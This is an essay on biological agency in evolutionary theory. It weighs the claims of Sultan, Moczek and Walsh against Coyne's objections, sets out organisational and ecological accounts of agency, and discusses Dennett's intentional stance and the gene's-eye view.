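Walsh then worked with two biologists, Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek, to build a research programme around agency. In *Bridging the explanatory gaps*, Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2021) define biological agency as a system's capacity to help maintain itself by adjusting its structure and activity to its circumstances. The system may be a cell, a tissue, an organism or a colony. They argue that this capacity helps explain how traits are determined, what offspring inherit and where complex new traits come from, all of which gene-focused research has left unexplained.

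The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne disputes all three in *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True.

Sultan and colleagues use body mass index, a measure of weight for height, as an example of how traits are determined. Researchers have found 115 places in the human genome where differences in DNA are associated with differences in this index, but together these explained less than 3 per cent of the variation among adults. An analysis of 700,000 people raised the figure to only 6 per cent. Sultan and colleagues think this points to a more fundamental problem than a shortage of data, because a body's own processes alter the effects of its genes in response to diet, behaviour and much else.

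Coyne replies that comparisons between relatives attribute 40 to 70 per cent of the variation in body mass index to genes, many of which are probably too rare or too weak in their effects for these studies to detect. For height, he says, studies with very large samples have accounted for nearly all of the genetic variation. On his figures, 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in body mass index is genetic but not yet traced to particular genes, and larger studies may trace it. The other 30 to 60 per cent is not genetic, but differences in diet may explain it without any reference to agency.

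Fruit flies show more clearly that genes do not determine traits by themselves. A biologist can raise flies of the same genotype at different temperatures and plot how a trait varies, which gives the genotype's norm of reaction for that trait. Levins and Lewontin report that normal flies have about 1,100 light-receptor cells in each eye if they develop at 15°C, but only 750 at 30°C. The mutations Ultrabar and Infrabar both reduce the number, but they respond to temperature in opposite ways. Their norms of reaction cross, so which mutation leaves a fly with more cells depends on the temperature. These results don't show that the fly is regulating anything, since having fewer eye cells in the heat may do it no good.

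The evidence on inheritance comes from knotweeds, common annual weeds that Sultan has studied for decades. She and her colleagues grew genetically identical *Polygonum persicaria* parents in either dry or moist soil, then grew the offspring in dry soil. *Inherited adaptation via transgenerational plasticity* reports that the offspring of the drought-stressed parents had longer, faster-growing roots and grew significantly more. The effect lasted two generations. In *DNA methylation mediates genetic variation for adaptive transgenerational plasticity*, Herman and Sultan (2016) tested whether methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, transmits this effect. Using 12 genetic lines, they concluded that methylation is involved and that the lines differ in how they respond.

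Coyne concedes that this result "looks like agency" but considers it an exception. He says such changes almost never last more than two or three generations, too short for lasting adaptation. The knotweed results are consistent with this limit, though they do show that plants can pass on a useful response to drought without genetic change. But genetic lines differ in this ability, so ordinary selection can act on it, and the experiments give no reason to think it evolved in some other way.

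The origin of new traits is the most ambitious of the three topics. Sultan and colleagues point out that selection, migration and random changes in gene frequencies can only sort variants that already exist, so mutation is the only conventional source of novelty. They claim that every attempt to explain complex new traits by one beneficial mutation at a time has failed, and suggest that the way organisms develop supplies some of the novelty. In one experiment, researchers raised bichirs, which are fish with lungs, where they had to walk on their fins. Within their lifetimes, the fish changed their gait, posture and skeletons in ways that parallel fossils of the animals whose descendants colonised the land.

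If fish like these had to live on land permanently, selection could favour genetic variants that made the changes more reliable. Some of these variants might already be present but hidden. Fruit flies nearly always have four bristles on one part of the back. Levins and Lewontin describe experiments in which severe disturbance during development caused the number to vary, and the differences were heritable.

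Coyne calls the claim about failed attempts "simply wrong". He cites a model by Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger in which a light-sensitive spot evolves into an eye with a lens in about 400,000 generations. The model shows that small steps can build an eye in a geologically short time, so the claim that all such attempts have failed is hard to defend. But the model assumes that there is enough variation for each step and doesn't explain where it comes from. Sultan and colleagues are fair to ask about that source, though the bichir example is only suggestive. Coyne thinks the bichirs' ancestors may already have evolved the ability to walk on their fins.

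### Knotweeds in rich and poor soil

An earlier knotweed experiment allows a comparison of the gene-focused and agential explanations of the same plants. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Polygonum persicaria. III* (Sultan and Bazzaz 1993) describes knotweeds from two sites in Massachusetts 150 kilometres apart, an abandoned field with moderately fertile soil and the bank of a pond, where the soil was almost pure sand. Sultan and Bazzaz collected fruits at both sites and raised plants from them in a glasshouse. They then took cuttings from seven plants of field origin and eight of pond origin, so that they could grow each of the 15 genotypes in several conditions at once.

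They planted 238 cuttings in separate pots and gave each 0.1, 1.0, 2.8 or 4.5 grams of fertiliser. The lowest dose was comparable to the pond soil, and the highest was far above normal for the region's soils. After 12 weeks they weighed the parts of each plant and measured its leaves. The table compares the plants in the poorest soil with those given the ample dose of 2.8 grams.

| Trait | Field plants | Pond plants |
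|---|---|---|
| Total plant mass | Fell by about three-quarters | Fell by about three-quarters |
| Ratio of roots to shoots | Rose from about 1:5 to 1:3 | Rose from nearly 1:4 to over 1:3 |
| Share of mass in leaves | Fell | Rose |
| Leaf area per gram of leaf | Rose | Fell slightly |
| Leaf area per gram of plant | No significant change | No significant change |
| Nitrogen concentration in leaves | No significant change | No significant change |

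The stability of the leaf nitrogen is striking, because the poorest soil contained 96 per cent less nitrogen. The leaf area per gram of plant matters because leaves capture the light on which growth depends. It is the product of two other quantities:

leaf area ÷ plant mass = (leaf mass ÷ plant mass) × (leaf area ÷ leaf mass)

The two populations kept this product roughly constant by opposite means. In poor soil, the field plants put less of their mass into leaves but made the leaves thinner, so each gram covered more area. The pond plants made slightly thicker leaves and put more of their mass into them.

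"Constant" slightly overstates the result. The experimenters found no significant difference, and for the field plants the test fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. With seven genotypes, they could have missed a real but modest change.

Sultan and Bazzaz explained the plants' flexibility by natural selection. The nutrients available to a plant vary over short distances and times, even within one site, so a lineage that specialised in rich or poor soil would often end up in the wrong kind. Shifting growth between roots and shoots may also reduce a plant's fitness little or not at all. Selection should therefore favour genotypes that can adjust to either soil over those that specialise. They also described a likely mechanism for the shift to roots. A hormone called abscisic acid builds up in nutrient-starved tissue and slows shoot growth, which leaves more carbohydrate for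 the roots. Their explanation relies on genotypes, norms of reaction and selection, and does not require the plants to have goals.

In Walsh's terms, the plant's goal is to keep functioning and set seed. Its repertoire includes growing more root, making thinner leaves and putting more of its mass into leaves. Poor sand gives a plant the opportunity to grow if its roots can spread widely enough. The field plants' leaves became thinner and the pond plants' leaves became thicker because each change helped keep leaf area in proportion to the rest of the plant. If we looked only at leaf thickness, the two populations would seem to respond to poor soil in contradictory ways.

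The agential explanation also predicts that if an experimenter stopped the field plants from thinning their leaves, they would compensate in some other way, perhaps by putting more mass into leaves as the pond plants do. Separate norms of reaction for each trait give no reason to expect this. The 1993 experiment did not test the prediction, and the standard view could also lead to it, since selection could have produced plants that compensate. Sultan and Bazzaz called the pattern homeostasis and noted that it depends on flexibility in the underlying traits.

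The two explanations are compatible. Selection explains how knotweeds evolved this flexibility, while the agential explanation describes how a living plant's responses fit together. Because the same data support both, the data can't show that standard theory leaves out a cause.

### What the defenders disclaim and what they claim

Other defenders agree with Sultan that agency need not involve conscious desire or anything beyond material processes. *The agency of organisms*, a page explaining niche construction theory, says that it neither rejects mechanism nor claims that organisms want to evolve. By "purposive" it means only that organisms engage in activities such as foraging and courtship, which have short-term, local goals, and it accepts that these activities evolved.

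Their claims for evolutionary theory are much bolder. In Big Biology's podcast episode *A retrospective on agency* (2023), Walsh describes the Modern Synthesis as a very powerful but very abstract theory. It takes a population of genotypes, gives each a growth rate, and calculates how the population will change. The growth rate combines everything an animal does to stay alive and breed into one number. Walsh objects that this leaves out the organisms themselves. The theory can track the spread of a better genotype without explaining what its carriers do that makes it better.

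This omission matters only if it causes biologists to miss something about evolution, since any useful theory leaves things out. Sultan and colleagues think it does. They suggest that when organisms meet new or stressful conditions, their development may bias variation towards forms that work. Mutations can still be random with respect to what the organism needs. If one lengthens a leg bone, for example, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels around it can grow to fit, so the leg still works. If this is common, more of the variation that selection acts on is functional than random mutation alone would suggest, and complex changes need fewer mutations. Standard theory can include this effect, but biologists would then have to explain some adaptations by how organisms develop as well as by selection among variants.

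*The agency of organisms* also rejects the idea that earlier selection fully explains what organisms do. In one sense this is obviously right, because how a hare flees also depends on where the fox is and what the hare has learned, but critics of agency accept this too. The claim is controversial only if it means that something remains unexplained after accounting for selection, mechanism and present circumstances. The knotweed experiments give no evidence of this, and *Biological agency* argues that the rest of biology gives none either.

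### Whether agency is another name for plasticity

Coyne's most damaging charge is that the concept of agency offers nothing new. He says he cannot distinguish agency, as Sultan and colleagues define it, from "good old" norms of reaction. A cat grows longer fur in winter because selection favoured cats that responded to cold in this way, and saying the cat has agency adds only confusion. Okasha similarly complains that "agency" is often a fancy synonym for plasticity.

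The charge is too quick, because plasticity includes changes that don't benefit the organism. Sultan (2000), in *Phenotypic plasticity for plant development, function and life history*, separates the unavoidable effects of stress from adjustments that help an organism cope with it. Knotweeds in poor soil are smaller because they lack nutrients, but they also invest more in roots, which helps them find more nutrients. The drought experiments show the same contrast between species. Drought-stressed parents of a related knotweed, *Polygonum hydropiper*, produced smaller seedlings with slower-growing roots. Both species are plastic, but only *P. persicaria* prepared its offspring for dry soil. Agency can also appear where a trait shows little or no plasticity. The knotweeds' leaf area per gram of plant stayed nearly constant across environments because other traits changed to compensate.

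Critics can answer that biologists already call these things adaptive plasticity and homeostasis. To make a stronger argument, defenders need examples of organisms doing more than following a rule that selection has supplied. Many plant responses look like such rules. Crowded plants grow tall in response to the colour of the light, because neighbouring leaves absorb red light and let far-red light through. Sultan describes experiments on *Impatiens* that varied the colour and the crowding separately. Tall plants did better in dense stands, while bushy plants did better without shade. The plants respond to the colour of the light even when growing tall won't help, so an experimenter can make them take the wrong form by changing the light.

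Coyne says he would change his mind if he saw organisms whose development adapts them to changes that could not conceivably have happened before, but he knows of none. The knotweeds come fairly close, because they kept up their reproduction at fertiliser levels more than double what counts as high for Massachusetts soils. But this species lives on disturbed ground, and a manure heap might produce similar levels, so its ancestors may well have encountered them.

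Coyne's own example of a goat that loses its front legs is more promising for the defenders. Such a goat may learn to walk on its hind legs, and its bones and muscles change shape to suit. He suggests that injuries may have been common in the past and that selection favoured goats that could compensate. But few wild goats can have survived the loss of both front legs, so selection is unlikely to have favoured walking upright in particular. It probably favoured something more general, such as bones and muscles that grow according to the loads on them. An explanation of the upright gait must also include the goat's repeated efforts to move, which put new loads on its hind legs. A norm of reaction can record this outcome once someone has seen it, but it doesn't explain how the goat came to walk upright.

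This is the best reply to the charge of synonymy. It uses "agency" for an organism's ability to find a workable response that selection never specifically favoured. Coyne could accept the goat's story and still say that evolved mechanisms produced every step of it, and Sultan would agree. But they would disagree about whether the goat's trying belongs in the explanation.

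## The case that self-maintenance makes organisms agents

Walsh's account of agency left open when a goal belongs to a system itself rather than to its owner or designer. On the organisational account of agency, which develops Kant's idea of self-organisation, a goal is an organism's own if pursuing it helps keep that organism in existence. A thermostat would last just as long if it let the room go cold, but a bacterium that stopped finding food would fall apart.

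### Work, constraints and closure

One starting point is a cycle that the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman described in 2000. Energy does useful work only when something channels its release. Gunpowder lit on open ground burns in a flash without propelling anything, but in a cannon it drives a ball across a field because the barrel lets the hot gas expand in only one direction. Making the barrel also takes work, which has to come from outside the cannon. In a cell, structures channel the release of energy, and some of the resulting work builds more of these structures.

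Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, call such a structure a constraint. Let A → B be a process and τ a length of time. C is a constraint on the process at the time scale τ if two conditions hold:

- The process runs differently because C is there.
- C stays the same over τ, in the respects that matter to the process.

An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction and is not changed by it, so it is a constraint on the time scale of the reaction. Over a longer period it decays and the cell has to make another.

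One constraint depends on a second if the second channels a process that repairs or replaces the first. A set of constraints has closure if each depends on at least one other in the set and helps maintain at least one other. Closure applies only to this dependence between constraints, since matter and energy must keep flowing through the system.

A bacterium's main constraints meet this definition.

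| Constraint | What it channels | What maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | The cell's chemical reactions | Ribosomes assemble new ones |
| Ribosomes | The assembly of proteins, including enzymes | Enzymes help to make their parts |
| Membrane | What enters and leaves the cell | Enzymes make its fatty molecules |
| DNA | The make-up of each protein | Enzymes copy and repair it |

We can trace the closure starting from an enzyme that makes the membrane's fatty molecules. The membrane keeps the cell's contents together, so the ribosomes can work. The ribosomes assemble proteins, including new copies of the enzyme. This maintenance also responds to conditions. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) describes how, if the membrane begins to harden, the cell adds more unsaturated fatty acids, which keep the membrane fluid.

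A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat vaporises wax, which burns, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. In a hurricane, moist air rises and its water condenses, which releases heat and draws in more moist air. Neither is thought to have closure. The wick and the wax channel the burning, but the flame only uses them up. It maintains a single overall pattern, without distinct parts that rebuild one another. A hurricane likewise does nothing to replenish the warm sea that feeds it. Relying on things they didn't make wouldn't be enough to rule out closure, since a bacterium doesn't make its food either.

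In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) think closure is highly unlikely outside biology, but they consider it an open controversy whether things like flames determine their own existence in some simpler way.

### From self-maintenance to goals and norms

The account derives goals from closure in four steps:

1. An organism's parts decay, so it lasts only as long as its own activity replaces them.
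2. The effects of its activity are therefore among the causes of its continued existence.
3. Its activity has an end that no designer gave it, which is to maintain the organisation that carries it out.
4. Processes and conditions are good or bad for the organism according to whether they help or hinder this.

Glucose is good for a bacterium that can live on it, though it has no value in itself. The bacterium can also fail to maintain itself, for instance by not repairing its membrane, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

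On this account, a part's function is its contribution to the organisation that maintains it. The heart pumps blood, which brings oxygen to the heart's own muscle. The heart's thumping makes no such contribution, so it is not a function. Unlike the selected-effects theory, this account gives the heart of a laboratory-made hare a function as soon as the heart begins to pump. The account still has difficulty with a heart that has stopped pumping.

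The third step is the weakest. A flame also exists partly because of its own effects, yet few people would say it ought to vaporise wax. Defenders have to show why interdependent parts create a norm when a single self-sustaining pattern does not. Fulda objects to deriving norms from self-maintenance at all. In his view, the fact that a system must do something to persist is only a fact about causes and doesn't make the action appropriate to a goal.

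He also objects that the account makes failure all-or-nothing. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed, but it doesn't die. I think this objection is less serious, because missing a meal still leaves the animal a little worse off. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) allows norms to be stronger or weaker and includes tensions that do not directly threaten the agent's existence.

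### Agency as the regulation of exchange

An organism needs matter and energy from outside, so some of its constraints have to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. The organisational account identifies agency with the activity of these constraints. A bacterium, for example, swims towards food by rotating a filament called a flagellum. The food keeps its metabolism going, and the metabolism maintains the flagellum. A plant bending towards light and a rabbit foraging also count as agency, but the rabbit's digestion does not, because it goes on inside the animal.

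Rosslenbroich and colleagues reject this boundary and count the inner processes of life as agency too. They point out how active a person's body is even at rest, when its cells turn over an estimated 1.7 kilograms an hour of ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy. But if there is no life without agency, as they hold, calling an organism an agent adds little to calling it alive. The narrower definition at least distinguishes a rabbit's behavior from the processes inside its body.

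Barandiaran and his co-authors set three conditions for agency:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, and doesn't need an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of some of the changes in how it and its surroundings interact.
- **Normativity.** The system makes these changes in accordance with norms that come from its own organisation.

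They apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium qualifies. The verdicts apply to particular interactions, so the kitten might well be an agent when it crawls towards its mother.

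Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. An agent need not supply the energy for what it does. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it. We also cannot always identify the agent by measuring whether the system or its surroundings has more influence. A person diving into the sea moves much like a person falling off a cliff, and gravity dominates both movements, though only the dive is an action.

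Barandiaran and colleagues begin with two equations of the same form as Levins and Lewontin's second pair:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. So far the relation is symmetrical. They then add a third equation:

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

Asymmetry means that, over some interval, the system's own state changes one of the conditions of its interaction with the environment. When a diver jumps, for example, her muscles take her from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. A gust of wind could make the same change by accident, but an agent makes such changes systematically. A thermostat also does this when it switches on the heating, so the other two requirements for agency have to exclude it. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that their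 treatment of asymmetry is incomplete.

Their definition counts all living things as agents but doesn't require agents to be alive. Habits or patterns of activity in a nervous system might also sustain themselves and generate norms. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions do not mention life, and uses this approach to argue that some groups, and some systems of people and machines, can be agents.

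### Whether the whole organism is the cause

Someone could accept all of this and still say that a pathway inside the bacterium, rather than the bacterium, causes it to swim. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, propose eight criteria that would together justify treating the whole organism as a cause. They regard each as necessary and as a matter of degree. The criteria answer four challenges:

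- The environment may determine what the organism does. Against this, an agent must keep itself physically distinct from its surroundings (thermodynamic autonomy), last through time (persistence) and generate activity from within (endogenous activity).
- One part may do all the causal work. In an agent, the parts must depend on one another too closely for this (holistic integration).
- The smallest physical constituents may fix everything. Potter and Mitchell require that they do not fully determine what happens next (low-level indeterminacy), and that different arrangements of them can produce the same larger pattern (multiple realisability).
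- An agent's beliefs and desires may cause its actions without the agent itself doing anything. Potter and Mitchell reply that these states get their meaning from the past (historicity) and have that meaning for the whole organism (agent-level normativity).

Their example of holistic integration is again the swimming bacterium. Biologists have traced a pathway from the receptors that detect food to the flagellum. But the cell's response to the same stimulus also depends on the state of its metabolism, so the pathway alone doesn't determine what the bacterium does. This is good evidence against a simple chain of causes, but weaker evidence that the whole cell is the cause, since a critic can count the parts that monitor metabolism as further causes.

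Their argument from multiple realisability is stronger. Suppose that a nerve cell fires if it receives enough signals in a short time, whatever their exact timing. If the signals that made it fire had been arranged differently but still fit this pattern, the cell would still have fired. Without the pattern, it would not have fired. Its firing therefore depends on the pattern and not on the exact arrangement of signals.

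This argument doesn't need low-level indeterminacy, because it would work just as well if physics fully determined which arrangement arrived. It also applies to things that are not agents, such as a thermostat, which responds to the air's temperature regardless of which of countless molecular arrangements produces it. Multiple realisability can show that larger patterns are causes, but the other criteria are needed to show that something is an agent.

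Potter and Mitchell also explain norms differently from the organisational account. They hold that food means something good to a bacterium because moving towards it helped the bacterium's ancestors survive. On the organisational account, food is good for the bacterium because of what it does for the bacterium now. The two views therefore disagree about the laboratory-made hare, which would have norms from the start on the organisational account but would have to acquire them by learning on Potter and Mitchell's.

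### Whether everything that evolves contains an agent

A more ambitious argument is that natural selection itself depends on agents:

1. Evolution by natural selection requires individuals that vary, pass on their differences and differ in fitness as a result.
2. Genes do not copy themselves. An organism has to develop to the point where it can reproduce, so the basic unit of evolution is a whole life cycle. The philosopher James Griesemer calls such a unit a reproducer.
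3. A life cycle continues only if a self-maintaining organisation persists within each generation and passes to the next without a break.
4. Such an organisation has to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, and this makes it an agent.

Anything able to evolve by natural selection would therefore be an agent or have agents among its parts. This reverses part of Mayr's account, in which selection produces goal-directed organisms. If the argument is right, selection could not have produced the first agents, because it could not begin without them.

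Viruses are a difficulty for this argument because they evolve but have no metabolism of their own. One can reply that the evolving system includes the cells they infect. That reply is harder to make for strands of RNA that evolve in a test tube, where chemists supply the enzyme that copies them. Including the chemists in the system would save the argument, but "contains an agent" would then mean very little.

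Even if the conclusion is true, it concerns what has to exist before selection can act. It doesn't follow that organisms' goals influence which variants spread.

### Behaviour that sacrifices survival

Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, have a single breeding season. They mate intensively for a few weeks while their stress hormones rise so high that their immune systems collapse, and then they all die. This behaviour is as clearly directed at an end as foraging is, but if an organism's goal is to maintain itself, the behaviour is a failure.

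One reply is that the organisation being maintained extends across generations, so the male helps to maintain it by having offspring. But then the goal belongs to something larger than the male. The account started from the fact that an organism ceases to exist unless it acts, and a male antechinus doesn't need offspring to go on existing.

For some animals, the larger system they belong to might itself be an agent. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but the sting may protect the colony. Mossio and Bich allow that biological systems larger than an organism, such as symbioses, could have closure. If a bee colony has closure, the bee's death can serve the colony's self-maintenance. This explanation doesn't apply to antechinuses, which have no such colony.

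Another reply is that not all norms concern survival. A male's drive to mate might be a self-sustaining pattern in his nervous system, with norms of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, but someone would have to show that the drive sustains itself.

Potter and Mitchell can explain the antechinus more easily, because they can say that selection favoured males that put all their resources into mating. This gives the right answer, but it relies on the evolutionary history that the organisational account was supposed to do without. The antechinus therefore counts against the claim that all of an organism's goals come from its self-maintenance. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that an organism must maintain itself for a time to pursue any goal.

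### Whether the account uses agency to explain anything

Fulda's main objection applies even when survival is at stake. He thinks the organisational account, which he calls constitutive, explains what an agent is but doesn't use agency to explain what agents do. When a bacterium swims towards glucose, for example, the account describes the receptors, the flagellum and the effect of the glucose on the cell's metabolism. These are all causes and effects, and the explanation would be the same if we never called the bacterium an agent.

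Fulda thinks this leaves out a pattern. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle turns. An amoeba hunting smaller cells behaves similarly, although it follows chemical traces and engulfs its prey. Walsh's account, which Fulda calls ecological, captures this pattern by citing the goal the two hunters share. They pursue it through quite different mechanisms, as *Stentor* and the hare do.

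Defenders of the constitutive account could reply, as Fulda notes, that closure gives a causal explanation without reducing the organism to a collection of mechanisms, and that this is all they need from agency. That would answer a reductionist, but the explanation would still rest on the organism's organisation rather than its agency.

The ecological account's weakness is that it draws no sharp line between agents and other things, because it defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another and doesn't specify what a system must be like inside to have them.

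Fulda traces the disagreement to two standards for what makes a concept scientific. Chemists define gold by its atomic structure, and the constitutive account tries to define agency by internal structure in the same way. Viscosity is different. Honey, water and milk are all viscous although their molecules differ, so physicists can define viscosity by how a fluid flows and then find out what produces it in each case. Fulda proposes to treat agency like viscosity, in two stages:

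1. Identify agents by the way they adjust their behaviour to goals and circumstances, using the ecological account.
2. Use closure of constraints to explain how organisms produce this behaviour, without making closure part of the definition.

This combination makes it hard to exclude guided missiles. A missile adjusts to its target much as a cheetah adjusts to a gazelle, so the first stage seems to class them together. Fulda excludes the missile because its designers gave it its goal, but this concerns the missile's origin rather than its behaviour. Closure was meant to settle whose goal it is, but it can't do so once it is no longer part of the definition.

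The comparison with viscosity also supports less than Fulda wants. Viscosity is real, and physicists need the concept, but it adds nothing to what the molecules do. If agency is like viscosity, organisms really are agents, but their mechanisms still produce all of their behavior. Fulda also holds that goals make some responses appropriate and others mistaken. Nothing about viscosity corresponds to this, so he needs a separate argument for it.

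## Genes as agents and whether the intentional stance describes anything real

In comparing agency with viscosity, Fulda treats agency as a pattern in behaviour that many different mechanisms can produce. The comparison does not explain what makes such a pattern real rather than just convenient for the observer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave an answer general enough to apply to genes, which biologists often describe as having their own interests and strategies.

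### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you want to know what move a chess computer will make next. Dennett distinguishes three ways of working it out.

From the physical stance, you measure the state of the machine's circuits and apply the laws of physics. This would work even if the machine were faulty, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, you ignore the physics and assume that the machine does what its designers built it to do. If you have the program, you can work through its instructions, though your prediction will fail if a part has broken. From the intentional stance, you treat the machine as a rational agent that knows the position and wants to win, and you predict that it will play its best move.

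The intentional stance takes the least work but is the riskiest because a weak program will often miss the best move. Dennett estimates that in chess it can usually rule out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three, which is a good result for someone who has never seen the program. People also use this stance on each other. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck because they will see it and won't want to be hit. Tracing the light to their eyes and the signals through their nerves would take too long.

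### When a pattern is real

The success of these predictions doesn't show that the computer wants anything. Dennett approaches that question through much simpler patterns.

Suppose a picture has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, and each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. You could send this picture to someone by listing each dot's colour, which takes 900 bits, or you could send a short description of the stripes. If nine dots are the wrong colour, you can add a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to give each position, so the exceptions take about 90 bits and the whole message is still far shorter than 900. But if every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, describing the stripes saves nothing.

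Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data. The pattern can be real even if nobody notices it or can think of the shorter description.

His next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick of a clock, each cell updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off.

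A glider is an arrangement of five cells. Applying the rule to it four times gives the following positions.

| Tick | Cells that are on (row, column) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3) |
| 1 | (2,1), (2,3), (3,2), (3,3), (4,2) |
| 2 | (2,3), (3,1), (3,3), (4,2), (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,2), (3,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3) |
| 4 | (2,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3), (4,4) |

At tick 4 the cells have the same arrangement as at tick 0, but one row lower and one column to the right. We can therefore find the glider at tick 400 by adding 100 to each of the original row and column numbers. Someone who worked cell by cell on a 200 by 200 grid would have to apply the rule 16 million times to get the same answer.

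Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a textbook section on such systems, answers the objection that gliders are not real because no cell in the grid moves. It points out that people are not made of the same biological cells over time either, and that hurricanes are only patterns of air flow.

Dennett's criterion needs some care here, because the five starting positions and the rule are also a very short description of everything that will happen. Brevity alone therefore doesn't favour talk of gliders. Treating the pattern as a glider makes prediction easier to calculate but less reliable, because the prediction fails if the glider runs into something.

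Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer from gliders and other patterns in the Game of Life, though it might need about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict it perfectly from the physical stance, because the rule has no exceptions and the whole grid is visible. But an observer who recognised it as a chess player could predict its next configuration far more quickly by looking for a good move. Dennett concludes that the chess-playing pattern is as real as the glider.

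### Whether the beliefs and goals are there

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was a realist in a stronger sense. He held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, like sentences in an inner language. On this view, behaviour is a noisy version of an orderly process inside the head, just as the striped picture is a clean set of stripes with errors added. This would explain why we can predict people's behaviour from their beliefs, and scientists would know to look for those structures. Okasha's preferred explanation of goal-directed behaviour is realist in this sense, because it involves an inner state that represents the goal.

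Dennett replies that a process with no stripes in it can also produce stripes. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced columns, then repeatedly picked three dots at random, one above another, and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges appeared, though no step drew an edge. Selection and learning can likewise make behaviour orderly without storing a copy of the order inside the organism. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics even though nothing in the bird represents them.

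Dennett calls the reasons behind this kind of order free-floating rationales. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo heaves its host's eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick will get more food without rivals. The chick is blind and a few hours old, so it presumably doesn't know this, and nobody represented the reason until a biologist worked it out.

One can object that a free-floating rationale is only the behaviour's function under the selected-effects theory, on which cuckoos eject eggs now because past cuckoos that did so left more offspring. The rationale adds no further cause, but it identifies what made ejecting eggs a good solution, and so when it would stop being one. If foster parents could feed a full nest as easily as a single chick, we would expect selection to stop favouring the behaviour.

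An instrumentalist thinks that beliefs and goals are only tools for prediction. The best argument for this view is that scientists often predict well from assumptions they know to be false. Economists, for example, sometimes assume that traders are perfectly rational. An instrumentalist can ask what a thermostat wants without having to argue that it wants anything.

Instrumentalists have difficulty explaining why some tools work and others don't. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett remarks that people have only got rich by selling these patterns, not by betting on them. A sailor off Maine does better with a chart of the coast than with a road map of Kansas because the chart accurately represents the coast. If attributing beliefs lets us predict behaviour much better than chance, the attributions presumably capture something real too.

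Dennett himself holds that beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. You can't find a lorry's centre of gravity by taking the lorry apart, but the lorry tips over when that point is no longer above its wheels. Beliefs can also be part of causal explanations. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this better from what passers-by will believe than from the sign's colour or lettering.

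Suppose that Brown and Jones have both predicted Ella's behaviour well for years, although they attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Brown now predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. On Dennett's middle position, even if Brown turns out to be right, there may be no fact about whose account describes Ella's real beliefs, because Jones may do just as well on other occasions. Many people would insist that there is such a fact.

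The position may also count too many patterns as real. McAllister points out that any set of data exhibits many patterns, so we need a way to tell which are evidence of something in the world. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. A glider would pass easily, but a pebble interpreted as a chess player would presumably fail, because the program would have to contain everything needed to play chess.

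The middle position is attractive for a hare. "It is trying to escape" can be true because it predicts the hare's movements well, even if the hare's brain contains no representation of safety. But the same reasoning would apply to anything else whose behavior we can predict well by attributing goals to it.

### What a gene wants

Richard Dawkins made the gene's-eye view famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). On this view, evolution is a competition between genes, and organisms are the vehicles that carry them. Dawkins built on work that George Williams and William Hamilton did in the 1960s. Persuasion's *Evolution Explains the Human Condition* summarizes their conclusion as the claim that an adaptation benefits genes, not the group or even the individual.

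In *The Selfish Gene Revisited*, Dawkins (2017) explains that he uses "gene" in a special sense, to mean any stretch of chromosome that could last for enough generations to serve as a unit of selection. A gene's success is the frequency of its copies in the population. An individual organism exists only once, so selection can't make it more common. Calling genes selfish means that the genes we find today are those whose effects led to more copies of themselves.

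To make the argument vivid, Hamilton suggested imagining that a gene is intelligent and can choose how its carrier behaves. Suppose it can make a squirrel give up one offspring to help a full sister raise three more. The gene has a half chance of being in each of the squirrel's offspring and a quarter chance of being in each of the sister's. Helping loses half a copy on average and gains three-quarters, so the gene should choose to help. Hamilton also stated the result from the organism's side, using inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its own reproduction and, weighted by relatedness, on that of its relatives. In *The Genetic Book of the Dead*, excerpted in Vietnamese in Znews' *Tiến hóa từ góc nhìn của gene*, Dawkins quotes both versions and finds the gene's much easier to follow.

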